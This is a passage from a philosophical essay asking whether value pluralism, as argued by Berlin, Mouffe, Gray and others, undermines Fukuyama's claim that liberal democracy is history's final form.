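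A and B are both unbeaten, meaning that no available alternative surpasses them, though neither has to be better than all the others. A perfect regime would score 10 in every column, which Berlin's conflict argument implies is impossible. His argument about new needs amounts to adding a column. If people came to value harmony with nature, and C scored 9 on it while A and B scored 3, A and B would no longer beat C.

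Strict pluralists may reject the scores themselves. Adding them up assumes that a point of liberty is worth some fixed amount of equality, which is false if the two values are incommensurable. One can drop the totals and compare the regimes column by column, but an even stricter pluralist would object to that too. Liberty includes freedom of speech, movement and contract, and a regime can have more of one and less of another, so even a single column may hide a conflict. If every comparison failed in this way, no regime would rank above another. Berlin doesn't go that far, since he thinks anyone who shares the common core of values can condemn a regime of mass murder.

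### Unbeaten or best

Warburton, in *Francis Fukuyama, the most misunderstood thinker of all time*, takes Fukuyama to have claimed that "no better way of organising society was going to emerge". This means that liberal democracy is unbeaten and will stay so. It doesn't require liberal democracy to be perfect, so Fukuyama can accept all eight of Berlin's steps and keep his claim. He could say that liberal democracy is regime A, and that every attempt to gain more equality or belonging by other means has produced something like C.

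Berlin refutes utopia more directly than he refutes Fukuyama. A society that "could not be improved on" can mean one that lacks nothing, which Berlin thinks nobody can conceive of, or one that no alternative surpasses, which is a coherent idea. The second reading helps Fukuyama, because conflict between values doesn't rule out such a society. To rule it out, one would have to show that for every society there is a better possible one, and Berlin's argument from conflict doesn't show that.

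Several orders may be unbeaten, however, and this is a bigger problem for Fukuyama because he spoke of *the* final form of human government. If two orders, A and B, are both unbeaten, people under A might reasonably switch to B because they had come to value equality more, and their grandchildren might reasonably switch back. Basic principles would then keep changing without getting better or worse overall.

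Whether this harms Fukuyama's thesis depends on what A and B are. If A is the United States and B is Sweden, they differ only in a trade-off that he already allows among liberal democracies, and his thesis survives. It is threatened only if some unbeaten order is not a liberal democracy. Such an order would be most likely to do well on belonging, because Fukuyama himself finds that liberal principles weaken communities. Pluralists disagree about whether the need for free choice among values rules out illiberal orders.

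Berlin's account of recognition challenges the thesis more directly. Late in the 1958 lecture, Berlin observes that people who want recognition as members of a nation, a class or a race may prefer bad government by their own kind, who at least treat them as somebody, to better government by outsiders. He regards recognition as a deep human need but denies that it is, strictly speaking, a need for liberty. If he is right, the desire for recognition can lead people away from liberal democracy as well as toward it. Fukuyama can answer that many nations are both independent and liberal. But a liberal state owes equal standing to everyone in it, and members of a majority who want the state to recognise them above others will regard equal standing as a defeat.

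### Berlin on the end of communism

Berlin lived to see the events that had prompted Fukuyama's essay. In October 1991 he discussed them at Oxford with Beata Polanowska-Sygulska, a Polish scholar of his work, in an interview published as *Hottentots and Phobias*. Some years earlier, he had told her that communism might last another hundred years. He was delighted to have been wrong, and called its collapse the best public event of his later life.

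Like Fukuyama, Berlin thought that most people were no longer living under an ideology fanatically forced on them, and that their values did not differ greatly from one society to another. But he drew no conclusion about the direction of history. He said he was not "a teleologist", nor a Hegelian or a Marxist, and that life has individual purposes but no universal one.

Polanowska-Sygulska asked Berlin what a country rebuilding itself almost from scratch should do. He declined to offer a blueprint, and said he had no clear answer to whether a market society is freer than a socialist one. He thought that in a good liberal society, people understand and tolerate each other as far as possible, and can pursue the largest number of aims without clashing too sharply. He also recommended trade-offs, so that some central values could be realised without too much harm to other values. He called this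 his "dull solution" and admitted that young people would not find it inspiring.

### Dworkin and the unity of values

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that liberty and equality conflict in the way Berlin supposed. His 2001 essay "Do Liberal Values Conflict?" questioned Berlin's definition of liberty, which counted any interference by others with what a person might want to do as a loss of liberty. By this definition, even the law against murder reduces liberty, although the loss is well justified. Dworkin replied that he is not wronged when the law stops him from killing his critics. He proposed that liberty is the freedom to do as one wishes with what is rightfully one's own, as long as one respects the moral rights of others.

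On this definition, a just tax takes away no liberty, because nobody had a right to keep the money. Suppose that regime B scores only 6 for liberty because of its high taxes. If the taxes are just, Dworkin would restore the lost points, and with 9 for liberty B would beat A. The seemingly permanent conflict would then be the result of a poor definition. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he extended the claim to values in general, arguing that each, properly understood, supports the others.

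If Dworkin is right, a complete ideal becomes possible again, which is more than Fukuyama needs. But Dworkin's method would not show that liberal democracy as it stands has achieved that ideal. People who disagree about which taxes are just will also disagree about how to define liberty, so the old dispute continues.

Suppose that officials rightly quarantine a man during an epidemic and he misses the birth of his daughter. Dworkin can say that nobody has wronged him. Berlin would agree, but would add that the man has still lost some freedom, for a good reason. Berlin's account seems closer to how the man would describe it. Berlin's claim was always that people lose something of value even when they choose rightly, and Dworkin can't refute that with a definition that counts only wrongful losses.

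Dworkin's stronger point is that being torn between two values doesn't show that there is no right answer, because people may just not have found it. Showing that there is none takes a further argument. Dworkin's point weakens Berlin's appeal to ordinary experience, in which uncertainty and real conflict feel much the same. It doesn't show that values are in harmony, since that also requires an argument.

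### Chang and parity

Ruth Chang, an American philosopher who has written on hard choices since the 1990s, accepts that there are many values but questions what follows from this. Philosophers usually assume that two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good. Chang argues that two things can also be comparable when neither is better and they are not equal, in which case they are *on a par*.

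She begins by showing that the two options need not be equally good. If they were, any small improvement to A would make it better than B. But if A's score for equality rises from 5 to 5.1, someone who could not choose between the regimes before will probably still be unable to choose, which suggests that they were never equally good.

Chang then argues that such options are comparable all the same. Her best-known example asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative artist. Many people would say neither, and would also deny that they were exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Chang then imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could make a painter no longer comparable with Mozart, so she concludes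 that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

The last step is open to doubt, because arguments from small steps often go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Perhaps it is vague whether Mozart is better than certain painters, and "parity" is only a name for that vagueness. Even then, sensible comparison would be possible outside the vague cases.

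Parity would make the moderate reading of Berlin more precise. People could say that A and B are on a par and that both are better than C, without having a scale that ranks A against B. They also would not have to treat a choice between A and B as arbitrary. Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to choose it. For example, someone might commit herself to a career in music when a career in law would have been neither better nor worse.

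Something similar may be true of countries. Citizens who have committed themselves to liberal democracy over several generations could have good reason to keep it, even if another order is on a par with it. That would explain why a country might stay liberal without proof that liberalism is best. But a country committed to the other order would have the same kind of reason to keep it, and Fukuyama would need a further argument to show why it should change.

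## The agonistic argument that conflict cannot be ended

Berlin recommended trade-offs to soften conflicts between values, but the agonists think a democracy needs conflict. Their name comes from *agon*, Greek for "contest". Wenman (2013) identifies pluralism, tragedy and the value of conflict as the core of their theory, and Berlin could have accepted the first two.

The best-known agonist is Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist who taught at the University of Westminster. She opened *The Return of the Political* (1993) with a retort to people who had announced the end of history. In the part of the introduction reissued as *For an Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe 2020), she observes that the collapse of communism led in many places to nationalism and ethnic conflict instead of pluralist democracy. This doesn't refute Fukuyama, who in 1989 had forecast nationalist violence. But Mouffe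 also makes the philosophical argument that a democracy whose citizens had settled its basic terms for good would no longer be a democracy.

### Why a "we" needs a "they"

Mouffe starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that words get their meaning from how they differ from other words. In an interview, *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, she gives his example of "mother", which would mean nothing without words such as "father" and "daughter". She thinks the same is true of identities, and since politics concerns groups, a political "we" always requires a "they".

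Mouffe mostly assumes that what is true of words is true of groups. Even if groups do define themselves by contrast, the contrast need not be with other living people. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2005 that a group can define itself against its own past, as West Germans partly did when they built a republic after Nazism. Liberal democracies might likewise define themselves against dictatorship. Fukuyama's recent remark that people who have lived under a dictatorship believe in liberalism suggests that this works, but only while they remember the dictatorship.

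Mouffe agrees that a "they" is also not necessarily an enemy. Norwegians know they aren't Swedes without feeling hostile toward them. In her account, difference becomes antagonism when "we" begin to see "them" as a threat to our existence. She claims only that this can always happen, whatever the groups differ about. Her main evidence is Yugoslavia, where people who had shared a state for decades went to war. Such a modest claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't rule out a final order. An order can last even if people could always turn on each other, and Fukuyama himself warned that they might start history again.

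### What a consensus leaves out

Mouffe also claims that every consensus excludes someone. She makes this argument most carefully in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), where she examines the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality could share just institutions for generations. He hoped that all "reasonable" citizens would find grounds in their own beliefs for accepting the same principles of justice.

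Mouffe points out that Rawls defines reasonable people partly by their lasting desire to cooperate on fair terms as free and equal citizens. She thinks this in effect defines them as people who already accept liberal principles. A theocrat who rejects the consensus therefore can't count against it, because his rejection shows that he is unreasonable. Mouffe would also keep the theocrat's principles out of the constitution. But she objects to Rawls presenting this political decision as a moral requirement, because that makes it harder to challenge as a decision.

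This is a good criticism of how Rawls describes his consensus, but a weak objection to the institutions he recommends. Mouffe also exaggerates when she says his ideal society would have no politics left, because, as she acknowledges, he thought several liberal conceptions of justice would probably compete in practice.

Mouffe's general argument uses "exclude" both for ruling out options and for shutting out people. A country that decides to drive on the right rules out driving on the left without excluding anyone. A constitution without an established church excludes the theocrat's programme, but he can still vote. A law that denies foreign residents the vote does exclude people. Every decision rules out some option by definition, but Mouffe needs a separate argument to show that every political order excludes people.

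Mouffe argues that democracy means rule by the people, so somebody has to determine who belongs to the people, and any boundary leaves others outside. This applies to every existing state, and Derrida's stateless person raises the same difficulty for Fukuyama. But it would not apply to a world state with universal citizenship. To rule out such a state, Mouffe has to fall back on her claim that every "we" needs a "they".

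### Hegemony

In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe argues that every social order began with political acts that its later practices conceal, so people eventually forget that somebody decided on the arrangements they live under. She calls the result hegemony, a dominance that makes one contestable order look natural or neutral. The term comes from the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci.

Mouffe's main example is the free-market economics that Margaret Thatcher defended by saying there was no alternative. She thinks social democrats such as Blair and Schröder accepted this claim in the 1990s and offered only to help people adjust. Voters could still change their government, but in her view they could no longer choose a different economic order.

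On this account, we would expect people living under a successful hegemony to believe that nobody could improve on liberal democracy, but we would expect the same if the belief were true. Most people now find it obvious that slavery is wrong. Abolitionists established that view by force as well as by argument, most violently in the American Civil War, but nobody concludes that the question should be reopened. The history of an order can show that people could have chosen differently, but not that they should have. When Mouffe says there is always an alternative, she means that another order is possible, whereas Anderson asked for a better one.

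### An ideal that defeats itself

Mouffe thinks liberal democracy joins two traditions that have no necessary connection. Liberals value the rule of law, human rights and individual liberty, while democrats value equality and the sovereignty of the people. These values can conflict, as when Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets in 2009. A defender of popular sovereignty has reason to respect that vote, while a defender of religious liberty has reason to object to it.

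Mouffe doesn't want either the liberal or the democratic tradition to prevail permanently over the other. People excluded from a democracy can appeal to universal rights to challenge its boundaries, but those rights need a particular people with institutions to enforce them. Each tradition therefore limits the other, which makes perfect liberty and perfect equality impossible. Mouffe regards this as an advantage because citizens can keep arguing about both.

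From this she concludes that a perfect pluralist democracy is a "self-refuting ideal". A democracy is pluralist because its citizens can legitimately disagree, so a final and rational agreement would end its pluralism. In 1993 she borrowed Derrida's phrase and wrote that such a democracy will always be "to come". Mouffe (2013) applies the same reasoning to the left in *Agonistics*, writing that people must abandon the hope of a perfectly harmonious society and that emancipation therefore cannot mean any form of communism.

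She also calls a consensus without exclusion a conceptual impossibility, which is closer to Berlin's argument. This is in tension with her claim that achieving such a consensus would destroy democracy, unless the danger comes from people who believe they have achieved it. Such people would treat anyone who still disagreed as irrational, and might use force against them without admitting that it was force.

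That danger is real, but it doesn't follow that every settled democracy faces it. Citizens may have stopped contesting the basic terms because they aren't allowed to, or because they have thought about the terms and accept them. In the second case they can still have the right to contest the terms, just as couples in a village where every marriage is happy still have the right to divorce. Mouffe could answer that free and general agreement never happens, or that opposition withers when nobody practises it. Both are claims about how people behave, so she would need evidence for them.

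### What Mouffe takes from Schmitt

Carl Schmitt was a German jurist who attacked parliamentary democracy in the 1920s and joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Mouffe says neither she nor the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau had read him when they wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), in which they first argued that antagonism cannot be eliminated. A friend later noticed that their argument resembled Schmitt's and recommended his work.

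Mouffe takes from Schmitt the ideas that politics involves a relation between friends and enemies and that liberals overlook this relation. They treat politics either as bargaining, as in economics, or as a search for what is just, as in morality. She also agrees with him that democratic equality holds among the members of a particular people.

Mouffe rejects Schmitt's conclusion that pluralist democracy is impossible. Schmitt thought that a democratic people had to be homogeneous and that a state could not survive real opposition within it, and he ended up defending authoritarian rule. Mouffe notices that Jürgen Habermas, who has nothing else in common with Schmitt politically, shares his assumption that antagonism and pluralism cannot coexist. She describes her project as thinking "with Schmitt, against Schmitt", and wants to keep both the pluralism that Schmitt gave up and the antagonism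 that Habermas gives up.

Mouffe changes the meaning of antagonism to make this argument. For Schmitt, it means enmity, which may lead to killing. Mouffe often uses the word for any political conflict that has no rational solution, but many such conflicts involve no hostility. If Berlin is right, a judge who has to choose between mercy and justice faces one even if she has no opponent. Pluralists can therefore show that reason will not end all disagreement, but this does not show that hostility is permanent, which Mouffe needs to support her warnings.

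### From enemy to adversary

Agonism is conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to contend. Antagonism in the narrow sense is conflict between enemies who want to be rid of each other. Mouffe calls adversaries "friendly enemies" because they share a political community but want to organise it differently.

The dispute over Britain's membership of the European Union took both forms. In Mouffe's account, people in the old industrial regions of northern England had lost a great deal through globalisation but did not at first blame the EU. The Leave campaign persuaded them to blame it, and combined many separate grievances into a single demand. She takes this as evidence that politicians create political identities instead of finding them ready-made.

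At its worst, the dispute was antagonistic. A week before the referendum in June 2016, a far-right extremist murdered Jo Cox, a Labour member of Parliament who supported staying in the EU. He gave his name in court as "death to traitors, freedom for Britain". That November, three judges ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin withdrawing, and the Daily Mail called them "enemies of the people" on its front page. On the other side, some Remainers dismissed Leave voters as ignorant racists who were not worth talking to.

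The agonistic form of the dispute can be just as deep. A Leaver may think that a people governs itself only if its own parliament makes its laws. A Remainer may think that a middle-sized country controls more of its future by making decisions with its neighbours. They could agree on every forecast about trade and still disagree, because they understand self-government differently. But the Leaver accepts that Remainers may campaign to rejoin the day after they lose, and the Remainer accepts that the result stands until voters change it. Mouffe cites Elias Canetti, who describes parliament as a battle in which the two armies have agreed not to kill each other and the fight ends when the votes are counted.

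The quarrel therefore remains, but each side regards the other differently. Mouffe also requires adversaries to accept the same procedures and to profess liberty and equality for all, however they interpret these. Anyone who refuses is still an enemy. This leaves the problem of who decides that somebody has refused. After the Brexit referendum, Leavers accused Remainers of defying the voters, and Remainers accused the government of defying Parliament. Mouffe admits that a democracy must limit pluralism, but she gives no rule for cases in which each side accuses the other of breaking those limits.

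### Lefort, Honig and Connolly

Claude Lefort, a French philosopher who wrote about democracy and totalitarianism, influenced Mouffe's account of modern democracy. Under a monarchy, he argued, the king embodied power and connected society to a higher authority. The democratic revolutions removed the king without replacing him, leaving power "an empty place" that governments occupy for a time but do not own. Marijanovic (2016), in *Working with and Against Chantal Mouffe for a Defence of Agonistic Democracy*, stresses Lefort's warning that people may want to fill the place again, with a power that embodies them and a state free from division.

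Mouffe accepts that democracies have no final guarantee of legitimacy, but she thinks Lefort's image of power as an empty place leaves out the tension between popular sovereignty and liberal rights. Her idea of hegemony also makes her more suspicious than he is, since one set of interests may win under every government even if nobody owns power under the rules. Lefort's version is easier for Fukuyama to accept, because a liberal democracy that always kept the place of power empty could last indefinitely. Lefort's argument would only rule out its rulers' claims to embody the people.

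The political theorist Bonnie Honig published *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* in the same year as Mouffe's *The Return of the Political*. She accuses philosophers as different as Kant and Rawls of trying to end politics by finding the right principles and leaving the rest to judges and administrators. She objects that any settlement produces "remainders", the people and parts of people that do not fit its rules. For example, a law that recognises only married couples as families leaves out two sisters who are bringing up a child together.

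Honig draws on Nietzsche and Hannah Arendt more than on Schmitt. A remainder can exist within one person, who may obey a rule and resent what it has made of her, so Honig doesn't need an enemy to explain why conflict continues. This seems to me a better basis for the agonistic argument than Mouffe's, because it is easier to believe that no set of rules fits everyone than that every group needs an opponent. But Fukuyama could give Honig the same answer he could give Derrida, that liberal governments can amend their rules.

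William Connolly, an American political theorist, comes closer to Mouffe in *Identity\Difference* (1991). Like her, he thinks identities depend on differences, but he is more interested in why people find differences threatening. In his view, people who want to be certain of their identity are tempted to treat those who differ as evil or sick. He recommends "agonistic respect", in which each side admits that others can reasonably contest its deepest convictions. Mouffe writes that she and Connolly agree on many points, though he concentrates on the paradox of difference and she on the paradox of liberal democracy.

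Connolly relies more on a change in people's attitudes, and Mouffe on organised groups that compete for power. Connolly asks a good deal of citizens, because he wants them to see their own deepest beliefs as contestable. A devout Catholic can defend an atheist's right to speak without seeing her faith that way, and Mouffe asks her only to respect that right.

### Does suppressed conflict return as extremism?

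In 1993, Mouffe predicted that if the main parties stopped offering voters a real choice, people who could no longer identify with the left or the right would turn to nation, ethnicity or religion, and would begin to see their opponents as enemies. She expected the extreme right to benefit, since it had already cast immigrants as the enemy. In the interview she recalls that there was little right-wing populism in Europe when she was arguing with admirers of Blair's "third way". The exceptions were Jean-Marie Le Pen's party in France, Jörg Haider's in Austria and the Vlaams Blok in Belgium.

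Such parties have since grown greatly, and some have entered government. The forecast came true, but that supports the reasoning behind it only if convergence between the main parties contributed to this growth.

Austria is a good case for Mouffe. The Social Democrats and the conservatives governed together from 1987 to 2000, and Haider's Freedom Party rose from just under 10 per cent of the vote in 1986 to about 27 per cent in 1999. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt, working with Anthony McGann, argued in *The Radical Right in Western Europe* (1995) that convergence between moderate parties gave the radical right its opportunity. Jae-Jae Spoon and Heike Klüver similarly found in *Party Convergence and Vote Switching* (2019) that European voters were more likely to leave mainstream parties when those parties held similar positions. But the parties that gain include greens and the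 radical left, which are legitimate adversaries by Mouffe's standards, so the finding supports her claim about disaffection better than her claim about extremism.

British evidence suggests that people without a party they like do not automatically look for an enemy. In *The New Politics of Class* (2017), Geoffrey Evans and James Tilley traced how Labour moved toward the middle class in its policies, language and candidates. Many working-class voters responded by not voting. However, Mouffe had mentioned apathy as well as extremism, and some of these non-voters may have turned out for the 2016 referendum.

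Other research challenges Mouffe's account. The Italian political scientist Piero Ignazi argued in the 1990s that the extreme right had gained from polarisation. On his account, conservative parties moved right in the 1980s and made subjects such as immigration and law and order respectable, and more radical parties then took them further. Tarik Abou-Chadi, Reto Mitteregger and Cas Mudde found in *Left Behind by the Working Class?* (2021) that few of the voters whom social democratic parties had lost went to the radical right, and far more went to greens or moderate conservatives. This counts against Mouffe's view that social democrats are largely responsible for the success of right-wing populism.

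The United States is also a difficult case for Mouffe, because its two main parties had been moving apart for decades when Donald Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016. She could reply that they had converged on what mattered, since both had supported free trade and globalisation. That is a reasonable point about trade, but if she can choose the relevant issue afterwards, she can find convergence before almost any populist victory. Yugoslavia, which she uses against Fukuyama, doesn't fit her explanation either. Communists had ruled it as a one-party state, so its wars didn't follow a centrist consensus between competing parties.

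Mouffe's proposed remedy also has a mixed record. She wants a left populism that unites many democratic demands against the powerful instead of against immigrants. She praises the French party La France Insoumise for winning over some strongholds of the National Front in 2017. Yet the National Front, under its new name, won about a third of the vote with its allies in the first round of the 2024 parliamentary election, up from 13 per cent in 2017. In Spain, the left-wing party Podemos broke up the old two-party system after 2014, and the far-right party Vox entered the national parliament in 2019. Both cases show that the extreme right can keep growing even when voters have a clear choice between left and right. They don't show that left populism helped the right, since immigration and Catalan separatism also mattered.

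The evidence moderately supports the claim that convergence helps outsiders, but it gives little support to Mouffe's explanation, because a much simpler one predicts the same thing. If two ice-cream sellers both move to the middle of a beach, a third can do good business at one end. Economists and political scientists have applied this reasoning to parties since the 1950s, without assuming that antagonism is permanent. Fukuyama's account of populism as a revolt against the narrow horizons of liberal life fits the American case better than Mouffe's, since people might feel this dissatisfaction even when the parties offer them a real choice.

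### Deliberation and institutions

Deliberative democrats hold that political decisions are legitimate when they result from free argument among equals. According to Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, Mouffe sees the central weakness of both Rawls and Habermas as a refusal to acknowledge conflict and pluralism at the deepest level. Their defenders answer that Habermas uses consensus as a standard and does not predict that people will reach it. For example, a woman can complain that a planning meeting was unfair because the developer's friends shouted everyone down, without believing that the town will ever agree about the car park. Mouffe thinks consensus is dangerous even as an ideal that people can only approach, because those who hold it will regard disagreement as a failure. Some of them may, but a person can object to an unfair discussion without regarding the remaining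 disagreement as a failure.

The deliberative democrats' better reply concerns Mouffe's own standards. She wants to challenge relations of subordination, and says some differences between people ought not to exist. If every agreement were only an expression of power, she could not explain why an agreement to end subordination is better than one that preserves it. Andrew Knops argued in *Agonism as Deliberation* (2007) that she relies on the kind of reasoned persuasion she criticises. She does, after all, try to convince readers by argument. In the interview, Mouffe says she doesn't claim to have the true conception of politics, only one that helps people understand more of what happens. But that claim also needs reasons her opponents could accept.

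John Dryzek, a deliberative democrat, worries about what happens in deeply divided societies when groups that already fear each other compete for control of the state. He suggests separating much of the discussion from the moment of decision, so that people can listen without risking defeat. Mouffe would probably regard this as avoiding politics, but some avoidance may be wise where the groups have recently been at war.

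Critics also complain that agonists propose few institutions. Longo, in *Reclaiming Popular Sovereignty*, a review of Mouffe's *For a Left Populism*, is not convinced that agonistic contestation will bring about the return of the political she wants. The complaint is not quite fair to Mouffe, who insists on parties, elections and representation. She criticised the 2011 protest movements Occupy Wall Street and the Spanish Indignados for rejecting such institutions, and argued that movements must work through the state to change much. Marijanovic gives protest a larger role because he thinks movements outside the institutions supply the alternatives that parties then take up.

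Liberal democracies already have parties and elections, and Mouffe says little about how she would change them. The obvious reforms would advance some of her aims but hinder others. Britain's voting system tends to give voters two large opposing parties, as she wants, but it leaves many smaller groups with hardly any seats. Proportional representation gives more groups a voice, but it usually produces coalitions, and coalitions between the main parties are one way voters lose a real choice. In *Institutionalizing Agonistic Democracy* (2011), Ed Wingenbach tried to supply the missing institutional detail and concluded that the most promising framework for agonists was a modified version of Rawls's political liberalism.

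## Whether pluralism makes liberalism the final order after all

Wingenbach looked for agonistic institutions and ended up with a version of Rawls's liberalism. His result suggests how Fukuyama could use pluralism to support his own thesis. If people will always disagree about ultimate values, they will always need rules for living with the disagreement. Europeans developed religious toleration and free speech largely for that purpose. Since the disagreement would never end, nobody would have reason to give them up.

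This argument supports a final framework rather than a final way of life. A final way of life would be the best answer to the question of how to live, while a final framework would be the best set of rules for people who answer it differently. A monastery's rule prescribes a way of life, but a law that lets anyone enter or leave a monastery is part of a framework. Berlin's argument that a perfect society is incoherent counts against a final way of life, but not obviously against a final framework, because people need a framework only if their values conflict.

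### From many values to liberal institutions

Berlin thought pluralism and liberty were connected, but he wavered over how closely. In the 1958 lecture, he wrote that people value freedom of choice so highly because they have to choose between ultimate ends. Decades later, he told the Iranian philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he believed in both pluralism and liberalism but saw no logical connection between them. He was right to be cautious, because even if somebody has to choose between values, it doesn't follow that each person should choose for herself. Parents, priests and parliaments make such choices too.

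William Galston, an American political theorist who had worked in the Clinton White House, tried to supply the missing steps in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are many genuine values, and no ranking of them holds for everyone.
2. Many ways of life are therefore legitimate, provided they meet a minimum standard of decency.
3. A government that forces one of them on everybody can't defend this by saying that it is the best life for all.
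4. Coercion needs a defence, and without that claim the government has none.
5. Governments should therefore leave individuals and groups free to live by their own values, as long as they respect the minimum and let their members leave.

The weakest step is the fourth, because the government may have another defence. Suppose a religious country requires all shops to close on the Sabbath. Its leaders may admit that other countries live well by other rules, and claim only that their own way of life is good, that it is theirs, and that it needs legal protection. If shops may open, a believer can still rest on the Sabbath, but she can no longer live in a town where everybody rests. Galston can object on behalf of a shopkeeper who doesn't share the faith. But to show that the shopkeeper's liberty outweighs the town's day of rest, he needs a presumption in favour of liberty, which doesn't follow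 from pluralism alone.

In 1994 George Crowder, an Australian political theorist, argued that pluralism gives liberalism no support, and Berlin and the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote a joint reply. By the time he published *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002), Crowder had changed his mind and argued that if many values are genuine, people have reason to prefer a society in which more of them can flourish, and that liberal societies have room for more of them than other societies do. He also argued that because no formula settles conflicts between values, people have to judge each case for themselves. To do this well, they must be able to question the customs they grew up with, so the state should help them become autonomous.

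Leo Strauss, one of Berlin's fiercest critics, stated a premise much like the one behind Crowder's argument from diversity. Martins (2015) reports in *Pluralism v. Relativism* that Strauss argued against Max Weber that even if no value ranks above another, a social scheme that satisfies two values is better than a narrower one. This argument works when the wider scheme gives up nothing, but a wider scheme usually gives up something, and then counting values doesn't settle which scheme is better.

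Diversity can exist between societies as well as within them. If ten countries are all liberal, people in each can choose among many ways of life, but nobody can live in a society organised entirely around a single faith. If one of the ten is such a society, the world contains an additional way of life. Crowder can reply that many people in that country never chose that way of life and can't easily leave it. This is a good reply, but it appeals to liberty rather than diversity.

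The argument from autonomy has a similar gap. It shows that whoever chooses between values should choose carefully, but a community could leave the hardest choices to its elders. Crowder and Galston both derive liberalism from pluralism, yet they disagree about how much autonomy a liberal state should require. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Galston defends such exemptions because they protect a legitimate way of life. Crowder's argument favours keeping the children in school, where they could learn to question their community's way of life.

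### Gray and the modus vivendi

John Gray, a British philosopher who taught at Oxford and later at the London School of Economics, is the best-known pluralist to deny that pluralism supports liberalism. He had been a liberal and an admirer of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, but in *Liberalisms* (1989) he gave up the search for universal foundations for liberalism. *John Gray gives up on finding universal foundations for liberalism* (Norton, 2021) republishes Norton's 1990 review of the book. Norton remarks there that he still believes in liberal societies but doesn't think liberalism suits every country, so giving up universal foundations need not mean giving up a preference for liberalism.

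Gray attacked Fukuyama in National Review in October 1989, predicting that if the Soviet Union broke up, the world would return to great-power rivalry and territorial claims. He later told Pawłowski and Puchejda (2017), in *How to preserve liberal values when institutions undermine them*, that events had proved him right, and that people eventually lose whatever they gain through better government. His 1989 forecast has held up better than Fukuyama's optimism about war between states, but it only concerns the direction of history. Even if every improvement is temporary, one form of government may still be better than the others while it lasts, and Gray agrees that some political systems are better than others.

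Gray also drew on his pluralism in a later article against Fukuyama, which The Wilson Quarterly's *The Present Danger* summarises. He argued that governments will always face unpleasant trade-offs, because promoting democracy can undermine stability and keeping the peace can mean neglecting human rights. Fukuyama could accept this, since a final framework may still leave governments with hard choices.

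Gray's more important argument starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition of incommensurability. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other, and some third option is, or could be, better than one of them without being better than the other. The imaginary regimes A and B meet this definition, because a slightly improved A might still not be better than B. Raz and Gray infer that reason can't guide a choice between such options. Martins explains that for Gray, people then make a "radical choice", which usually reflects the history and customs they already share. If reason can't guide the choice between A and B, the people of B have no rational grounds for becoming like A.

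Chang's account of parity weakens this inference, because two options may be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. But parity doesn't restore a universal reason to prefer A.

Gray also finds conflict within liberty. American courts protect a speaker who denies the Holocaust, while German courts can send him to prison. Each country protects some people's freedom but leaves others less free, and Gray doubts that we can tell from the idea of liberty which country has the right balance. If he is right, "the liberal framework" is a family of frameworks that settle the same conflicts in different ways.

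According to Martins, Gray denies that his pluralism makes him a relativist. He thinks that some goods and evils are the same for all human beings, but that people can reasonably settle conflicts between them in different ways. He therefore holds that more worthwhile ways of life exist than a liberal society can contain. His examples include Hinduism, Shintoism and Orthodox Judaism. These are odd choices, since all three have thriving communities in liberal democracies. They support his point only if some worthwhile form of them needs the whole society to take part, as when an entire town rests on the Sabbath.

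In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray distinguishes two ideas of toleration. Liberals such as Locke and Kant hoped that tolerant societies would eventually agree on the best way to live. Hobbes and Hume wanted peace between people who would never agree. Gray sides with Hobbes and Hume, and proposes a modus vivendi, or peaceful coexistence between ways of life that share no ideal of justice. Liberal institutions are one way to achieve this, but empires sometimes achieved it too. In a review of Fukuyama's book *Identity*, Gray (2018) points to Alexandria and Trieste, where diverse communities lived together under imperial rule. He admits that the empires were exploitative and discriminatory, but notes that ethnic cleansing followed their collapse.

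The Ottoman Empire, for example, let Christian and Jewish communities run many of their own affairs, including family law. For centuries it also punished Muslims who left their faith, in principle with death. Such an arrangement can keep the peace between communities without protecting individuals from their own community. Galston's framework would rule it out, because he requires every group to let its members leave.

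Gray would probably rule it out today too. In *Two Faces of Liberalism*, he says that under modern conditions a legitimate regime needs the rule of law, representative institutions, a government that citizens can remove without violence, and protection for minorities. Few non-liberal regimes meet these conditions. He could drop some of them, but then he would have to explain why people who suffer under the resulting peace should accept it. He denies that peace is a supreme value, and argues only that most ways of life have an interest in it. A persecuted minority may have a stronger interest in getting rid of its rulers.

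### Strauss's charge against Berlin

Strauss, a German-born philosopher who taught Allan Bloom at Chicago, criticised Berlin from the opposite direction. He thought that people could judge societies only by a universal standard of right, and that Berlin had abandoned it. Legenhausen (2020), in *Leo Strauss and the Threat of Moral Relativism*, finds three arguments against Berlin in Strauss's 1961 essay "Relativism".

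The best-known criticism concerns Berlin's view that everyone needs a minimum of liberty that nobody may violate. Berlin said that a genuine belief in this minimum involves an "absolute stand", but he also denied that any one value outranks all the others. Strauss concluded that Berlin's liberalism "cannot live without an absolute basis and cannot live with an absolute basis".

Berlin has a reasonable defence. He denied that one ranking settles every conflict of values, but he did not deny that some acts are always wrong. A doctor may have no formula for weighing a longer life against a more comfortable one and still be certain that she mustn't kill one patient to give his organs to others. Similarly, Berlin can hold that every society must respect the minimum of liberty.

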